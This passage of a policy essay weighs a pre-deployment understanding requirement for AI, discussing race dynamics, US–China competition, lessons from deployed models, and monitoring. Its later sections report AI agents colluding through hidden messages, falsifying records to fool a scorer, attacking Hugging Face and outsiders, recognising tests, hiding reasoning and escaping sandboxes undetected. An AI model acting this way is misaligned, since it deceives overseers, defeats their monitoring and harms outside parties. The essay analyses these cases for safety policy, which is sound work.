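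In another version of the model, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), again capped at 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with four teams and 33% with three, so the race would be safer if one of the four left. More surprisingly, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

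The late-2026 race looks more like the one with two near-equal leaders, although it has more than three teams. Whether one company's exit would help depends on how close the others are to the remaining leader. The model can't be used to determine this. It has one winner and one moment of victory, and followers don't learn from the leader. It also assumes that all teams have the same attitude to risk, so they cut corners because the race is close rather than because some are reckless by nature.

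### One country acting alone

The effect would depend heavily on which government adopted the requirement. If only the European Union did, development would hardly slow, because American and Chinese developers could sell elsewhere and leave Europeans with older models. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld a model from Europe and blamed the unpredictability of European rules.

If the United States adopted the requirement, the main developers left would be Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated on December 3, 2026, that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7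 months behind on cyber*. These figures compare only public models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between what the two countries can build is probably wider.

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but the national totals are unlikely to be close.

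Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Huawei's chips may fill some of the gap. DeepSeek already uses them to run one of its models for customers, but training a frontier model is much more demanding.

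American businesses could still switch to Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and other companies already use them because they are cheap and easy to customise, according to a November report by two Republican committee chairmen in the House. The law could forbid American firms to use an unexplained foreign model, and large firms would mostly obey, but stopping individuals from downloading one would be much harder. If the requirement covered only sales within the United States, American developers might also release new models abroad, much as gun makers sold new pistols outside California.

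### What followers learn from leaders

The gap is only three months partly because the followers learn from the leaders. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Followers also learn which ideas work. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering could greatly improve its results in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek, which then knew the approach was worth trying, released a comparable model four months later.

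A follower would lose much of this help if the leader stopped. The follower could keep copying the leader's last public model, but after catching up it would have to find the next improvements itself. If a follower is *g* months behind and keeps a fraction *r* of its current speed, it catches up after *g*/*r* months. The table assumes that the leader makes no progress in the meantime.

| Follower's speed after the leader stops | Three months behind | Seven months behind |
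|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 28 months |

Moonshot's reported forecast suggests that losing rented chips might by itself halve the company's speed, if releases are a fair measure of progress. Losing a leader to learn from would slow it further. But even the most favourable figure in the table is shorter than the likely wait for understanding. On Amodei's optimistic bet, a dependable scan is still at least 40 months away. For a three-month lead to last that long, followers would have to slow to less than a tenth of their present speed.

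The short American lead is also why Lifland would follow a pause with an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

A ban only on releasing models might affect followers more than leaders. American companies would keep improving their models in private, while Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy. The American technical lead could then grow even as Chinese companies began selling the public better models than American companies did. Followers would also have a stronger reason to steal models, because they could no longer learn from released ones.

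### Whether the others are less careful

A company that voluntarily adopts an understanding requirement is probably more careful than one that refuses, so a voluntary rule would tend to remove careful developers from the race. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued in 2023 that a halt by one company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors". This objection is weaker against a national law. An American law would stop every American developer, careful or not, so its effect would depend on how careful they are as a group compared with developers in other countries.

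There is some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center is part of a government that is competing with China, and the models are now old, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety grades, Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, while DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, failed, partly because Chinese companies publish less about their safety work.

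Releasing a model's weights adds a risk, since the developer can't recall them and users can train the safeguards away. But outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in detail, and Goodfire used a Chinese one for its work on legible neurons. Buterin is sympathetic to open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, who spread a powerful technology that might otherwise belong to a few people in one country.

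China also regulates its developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before release, though officials care largely about political content. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control.

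The leading American companies also can't assume that they are careful themselves. The best-known loss-of-control incident of 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. However, CA23 says that Anthropic's models are clearly less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that Anthropic has probably led some competitors to improve their safety practices. If so, Anthropic's withdrawal might make its rivals less careful. But its influence could also continue during a pause, because a company that stopped selling new models to make a point would set quite a strong example.

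Amodei's fear of China is only partly about carefulness. In his November essay, he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends heavily on how its developers train and inspect it, whatever country they are in. He also fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI that worked as intended, and better safety practices in Beijing would not remove that fear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. These are good questions if the lead is a few months, but they matter less if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a short lead could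 then become a long one.

### Work that continues out of sight

Some of the displacement might happen inside the companies the law covers, if the law let them use unreleased models for AI research. They would have a good reason to do so, since their rivals would be doing the same. They would also have more chips for research, including those they would otherwise have needed to serve a new model to customers.

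A developer could even profit from a model without releasing it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Under a rule that covered only release, the company could do the same with software or drug designs. Older models would still bring in money. Investors might tire of paying for research that never led to a new product, though perhaps not for several years.

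A partial restriction might slow AI development very little, judging by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland reports that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Restricting internal use has more effect. If companies applied Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to every improved model, starting in January 2027, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a ban on sales alone would do little to slow AI research inside companies.

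It would also make that research harder for outsiders to see. The public now learns roughly what the leading companies can build when they release new models. Without releases, governments would have to rely on leaks, company reports and the evaluators who have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies admit those evaluators voluntarily, so a legislature that barred new releases would need to make their access compulsory.

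### Agreement between the main powers

A rule that bound both the United States and China would prevent most of the displacement, because the remaining developers, such as Mistral in France, have much less computing power. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Alexander, a supporter of a pause proposes that both countries stop training and keep running their existing models, but the opponent keeps answering as if the United States would stop alone. The supporter admits to real worries that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

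In mid-September 2026, the American and Chinese governments both seemed to refuse a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump ruled one out because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to stay ahead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American companies' calls for pacing as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Amodei's essay is unlikely to have helped, since it called for global coordination while warning that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

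Later in September, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this. This is quick progress for ten weeks, but it is still a long way from a limit on training or release, and neither side has publicly proposed requiring mechanistic understanding before deployment.

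China would have reasons both to accept and to reject a joint halt. A freeze would lock in the American lead, and Chinese officials could easily see it as another attempt to contain their country, especially so soon after the new chip rule. But if they expect the chip shortage to leave them further behind, a freeze while they are only three months behind might look attractive. Trump, by contrast, has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the more confident American officials are that their lead will grow, the less they will want to stop.

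Each country could easily check whether the other was releasing new models, but checking whether an explanation of a model was correct would be far harder. Foreign examiners would need the model's parameters and perhaps its training records, which neither country would want to give its main competitor. Each country could examine its own developers' models instead, but its examiners would be under pressure to pass a model that the government wanted. The governments might find it easier to agree on a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips without looking inside a model.

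A wider agreement is even less advanced. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. No treaty could take back the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and anyone with enough chips can keep training them.

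## What safety researchers learn only from deployed systems

Critics say an understanding requirement could also slow the research needed to meet it. AI companies release models partly to find out what is wrong with them, and users report faults that the companies' own testers missed. If the requirement stopped new releases, those reports would cover only old models.

### Learning by gradual release

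OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a statement in which the company says it used to expect one sudden jump from toy systems to AI that changes the world. The only way to prepare for such a jump was to practice, so in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a weak text generator by later standards, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system".

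One thing release adds is a huge number of users. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in ten million. The number of conversations, *n*, that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 30 \text{ million}$$

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. The other inputs to the table are invented.

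| Who uses the model | Conversations a week | Time to a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 testers, 100 conversations each | 100,000 | Nearly 6 years |
| A trial with 1 million users, 5 each | 5 million | 6 weeks |
| The public, 500 million users, 5 each | 2.5 billion | 2 hours |

A company could have AI agents play the users and hold 30 million conversations before release. But the agents would mostly try things that somebody had anticipated, so they would miss many of the unexpected things the public does. Somebody would also have to notice any faults that appeared in the conversations.

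The other argument for continuing is that stronger models have problems that weaker ones can't have. For example, a model that loses track of a task after an hour can't show failures that appear only on the third day. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists swarms of agents, long tasks and memory as sources of trouble that short tests are bad at revealing. It proposes a minimum testing period before any internal use, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Studying these problems requires the stronger model, but not necessarily its public release.

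### Faults that users found

In February 2023 Microsoft let the first members of the public try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. It capped conversations at five turns.

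OpenAI had a similar surprise on April 24 and 25, 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs up from users, who sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

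The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update before launch and liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of these good results. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

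Without users, OpenAI would have found it hard to learn how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. The flattery would have been easier to detect without them, because researchers had already published tests for sycophancy and OpenAI's own experts had sensed something wrong. A larger trial would probably not have helped, since the company was measuring user approval and users approved of the flattering responses.

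The 2026 case is sillier, but it says more about how faults spread. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff who looked into it found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. This did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentioned goblins more often still. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause by sorting live traffic. One optional personality, called Nerdy, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Response for response, it mentioned them

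$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did. The reward signal that trained the Nerdy style had been giving higher marks to answers with creatures in them, in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked. The habit had then spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI suspects that it spread partly because the company reuses models' own answers as training data.

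The goblin habit was harmless, but a worse one could spread the same way. OpenAI's staff found the cause by comparing the model's answers with the rewards it had received for them, without having to trace a circuit. The investigation gave them new tools for auditing models and taught them what to look for, so they noticed the goblins immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5.

### Pause to do what?

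In early September 2026 Senator Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI, quoting the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Patel objected because he thought pausing at that point would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to ensure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion were aligned, closely monitored and able to align their successors. He also warned, much as Belrose had in 2023, that computing power would keep accumulating during a pause.

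Amodei asks the same question about 2023 in his September essay. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or engage in serious deception, cheating or hacking. The models of 2026 do all these things, so he thinks researchers now have plenty to study.

His comparison of the 2023 models to bacteria fits behavioral research better than interpretability. Biologists learned how genes switch on and off largely by studying bacteria, and interpretability researchers likewise learned much of what they know about features and circuits from models that were small or weak even at the time. They would have lost less from a pause in 2023 than people studying deception would have.

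Supporters of a pause have given Patel several answers about how to use the time. Alexander suggests that people could spend a decades-long pause on alignment research or on making humans more intelligent. Christiano wants time to secure models against theft. In his interview with Patel, Christiano also says that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Under an understanding requirement, the answer is unusually definite, since researchers would spend the time explaining the models. Patel might still find this answer incomplete, because an explanation could show that a model was misaligned, but somebody would then have to align it.

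Others doubt that the time would ever be available. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August 2026, records a conversation between a supporter of pausing and antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs. antra calls doing the science during a pause a "pipe dream", because anyone who cheats can profit greatly from AI in secret. A hidden nuclear weapon, by contrast, is of little everyday use to a country. antra expects any limit on training to hold for three or four years at most, but gives no evidence for that figure. The supporter replied that a plan worked out in advance could create better incentives, and that small companies could try new approaches to alignment in the meantime, but came away more wary of pausing than before. If antra's estimate is right, a pause that began now would break down at about the earliest date on which Amodei expects a dependable scan.

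### Old models and private trials

Researchers have identified only a small share of the features and circuits in any commercial model, so they would still have plenty to explain during a pause. The public would also keep using existing models and finding faults in them. Amodei's "gold mine" remark therefore supports stopping now at least as well as it supports his own plan to slow down.

Companies can learn a good deal without a public release. Their employees use new models every day, and selected customers can try them under contract. OpenAI's staff, for example, spotted the goblins in GPT-5.5 while testing it. But employees can miss something large for a long time. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and the company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

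*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about June 2026 on an AI Futures Project newsletter, guesses that a release to a few partners misses most of the benefits of a public one. Full release shows what a model can do, makes far more people aware of it, and lets outside researchers use the model in their own safety work. The guess seems right about public awareness but is less convincing about faults, because a trial with a million users would catch all but the rarest. An understanding requirement could allow such trials, though a trial that large is hard to distinguish from a release.

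METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that even if a company keeps a model internal, thieves could steal it and employees could misuse it in secret. Tests before release do little to prevent theft.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, therefore proposes reversing the usual order, so that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. He reasons that if a company's monitors can't catch a user who is making a bioweapon, they won't catch a swarm of agents sabotaging the next model. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, sums this up as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a similar rule without the 90-day minimum.

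Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if nobody intervenes. Before a release, a company has to build misuse filters, consult its lawyers and train the model for jobs such as designing slides, none of which speeds up its research. Requiring companies to understand a model only before release would widen the gap further. They would build each new model with the help of one that no outsider had tried. If Congress also barred companies from using unreleased models for AI research, a company could not use a new model for that research until somebody had explained it. Only models already on sale could then help to build new ones, which is much closer to a full pause than either rule alone.

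### Whether the failures are survivable

ChatGPT's users put up with the flattering update for about four days and with the goblins for months, and OpenAI could undo both. Learning from release depends on failures being visible and small enough to recover from, as these were. If a model caused a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to apply the lesson. A model hiding its aims could also behave well in billions of conversations while it waited for an opportunity, so a trouble-free release would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

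*Beware delaying public deployment* replies that frequent releases keep each step small, whereas a long delay ends in a jump that society isn't ready for. The post judged the risk of global catastrophe from the models of mid-2026 to be low. It concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that rivals can use a released model in their own AI research, which it calls plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Small steps make it more likely that the first failure will be recoverable, but they can't guarantee it, and the case for learning from deployment gets weaker as models become more capable.

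The failures of 2026 have been fairly lucky ones. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz says that people can be horrified by OpenAI's security and also grateful for it, because it let the Hugging Face failure appear in an easy, preventable form. The host adds that the incident becomes more frightening the less reckless OpenAI turns out to have been.

### Which knowledge a pause would cut off

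| What researchers need | Examples | If the law bars only release | If it also bars training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | How people come to depend on a model, how criminals misuse it, very rare faults | Stops for new models | Stops for new models |
| A stronger model, released or not | How swarms of agents behave, whether old methods work on new models | Continues inside companies | Stops |
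| Neither | Explaining existing models, building tests with planted flaws, protecting models from theft | Continues | Continues |

Better testing can move a fault down this table. OpenAI needed millions of users to discover the flattery in 2025, but it has since started testing for sycophancy before release.

Most interpretability research needs access to a network's parameters, not wide deployment or a stronger model. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a closed model, outside researchers can send it questions but can't see its parameters. A ban on such releases would therefore hinder their interpretability work only slightly, much less than a ban on new open-weight models, such as the one Goodfire studied.

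Some of the research needs stronger models. Researchers can't check whether today's methods still work on the next generation of models until someone builds it, and stronger agents would do more of the labelling and testing. A ban on training would stop both kinds of work. If only release were banned, only developers could do this work, and universities would have to use older agents.

The reliable-detection standard benefits most from wide deployment. The faults that users find make good tests because, unlike planted flaws, they arose by accident, and somebody later worked out the cause. An examiner could give inspectors the April 2025 version of GPT-4o without naming it and ask what was wrong with it. A complete account of a model's mechanisms does not depend on such cases. A ban on release would therefore most slow progress towards the standard that developers have the best chance of meeting,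 although models already released have supplied some cases and would continue to do so.

Losing revenue may be a bigger problem for research than losing evidence from deployed systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ two of the leading interpretability teams, and a company that couldn't sell new models might have to cut its research budget, though it would have good reason to spare the team whose results could end the ban. If it cut that team anyway, government grants could pay the researchers to continue elsewhere, but they would lose access to the company's newest models unless the law required the company to provide it.

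## The risks of deploying without understanding, and how many understanding would remove

Supporters of an understanding requirement accept these drawbacks of waiting because they fear something worse. A developer might release a model with a dangerous aim that no test has revealed, and the model might act on it once it is running in millions of places and is hard to switch off. An inspector who could read the aim from the network's internals would find it before release. But waiting would prevent little harm if ordinary tests already find such aims, or if most of the danger comes from other sources.

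### Models that recognise tests

Ordinary tests are becoming less trustworthy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

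Models don't always disclose when they suspect they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. In the worst case, it never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a fraction *r* of tests and misbehaves in a fraction *b* of the situations where it suspects nothing, testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of

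$$(1-r) \times b$$

If *r* is 96% and *b* is 5%, the problem appears in 0.2% of trials. Testers would need about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 59 if the model never recognised a test.

Nobody knows how close real models are to this worst case. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2. Tools that read the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more once researchers suppressed its awareness of tests, suggests that the effect can be large enough to matter. AISI gave a similar caveat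 about earlier Claude models that did well in its tests. It could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was testing them.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This works best when a model has to write out its reasoning, and newer models need to do so less. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. ifeng reports that no model AISI had tested before got beyond problems that take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rougher estimate of 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

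When OpenAI released its Astra model, it acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models do this without being told to.

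In another AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Counting refusals, it escaped undetected in about 16% of episodes. The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, so the system they tested was not quite the one customers would use.

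AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

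Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model showed less sandbox-breaking behaviour than earlier ones. That is probably a real improvement, but a model that had only become better at spotting tests could show the same drop, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

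### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of 2026 is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information.

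In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break in the required way, and agents given those targets began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a way to leave messages for the others. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

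The agents put much of this work into deceiving the automated scorer, which they believed would read the records of their actions. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated soon took part.

About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained entries the agents had falsified, though all the falsifications they found were small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and did little to disguise their written reasoning. Someone reading that reasoning at the time could probably have stopped them without knowing anything about the models' internal circuits. But there was so much text that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI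 analysis to get through it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

A ban on releasing unexplained models would not have prevented any of this. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but these ran in the same internal test with their hacking filters switched off.

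Other incidents followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. All four happened during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

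In July, during one of AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

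These incidents all happened during model testing, which an understanding requirement would have to allow. Even a rule that covered internal use would therefore have to regulate testing as well. Better containment would help, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

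### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic nonetheless rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low. Until August it rated the risk from its models as "very low", and it says it raised the rating because the incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects it in all situations. It expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Part of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

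Outside checks on the rating are limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own document and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but says such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes".

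The rating concerns Anthropic's current models, so someone could accept it and still fear later ones. It supports keeping the current models on sale more strongly than it supports releasing their successors without understanding how they work.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of the risk from future AI differ by a factor of thousands. In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no time limit. Other researchers in the same survey were asked for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should have been lower, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. The wording of the question apparently affected the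 answers as much as the researchers' knowledge did.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting world events. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. They clearly underestimated the speed of progress, but this doesn't show whether they also underestimated the danger.

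Individual estimates cover almost the whole scale:

- Yann LeCun, who used to lead Meta's AI research, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%.
- Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years.
- Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He gave no period, and the phrase could cover much more than extinction.
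- Christiano's estimate of an AI takeover within a year, closer to 10% than 1%, concerns a much shorter period than the others.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance of extinction within a century above 99%.

These numbers all rest on very little evidence. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and forecasters often predict different events over different periods. People who expect disaster are more likely to go into AI safety, so a high average among safety researchers is weak evidence. A low estimate from someone whose company sells AI is weak evidence too. The incidents of 2026 show that agents will sometimes break rules and attack outsiders to pass a test. Forecasters would most like to know whether the same agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that.

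### Whether an inspector would find deception

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in superintelligent AI, where "reliably" means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability was the way to achieve that reliability. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computations is much harder. Nanda thinks people who argue this way judge behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability.

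The main difficulty Nanda sees is proving that something is absent. It is unclear whether ruling out deception would require explaining 90% of a network or 99.99%. Networks seem to contain some tidy structures and a great many odd rules for special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but isn't sure. Researchers also have no known correct answers to check their explanations against, and a capable enough model might learn to compute in ways their tools couldn't interpret.

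Nanda does not think other methods would be reliable either. He admits he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover, and he expects interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several. Probes that need little compute could monitor all of a model's traffic and pass suspicious cases to a slower check. Researchers could also suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, or investigate strange behaviour after the fact.

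An imperfect safeguard is most useful if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and an internal scan misses 10%. Together they miss only 3% if their failures are independent, but they miss 10% if the tests also miss every model the scan misses, because the tests then catch nothing that the scan doesn't.

The argument for relying more on internal evidence is that a model controls its answers and, to some degree, its written reasoning, whereas any information it uses to deceive people has to be somewhere in its activations. Lindsey considers tools that inspect those activations more urgent now that less of a model's thinking appears in its outputs. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to be able to inspect activations too. It warns that without this access, evaluators and governments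 may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous safety claims about loss of control.

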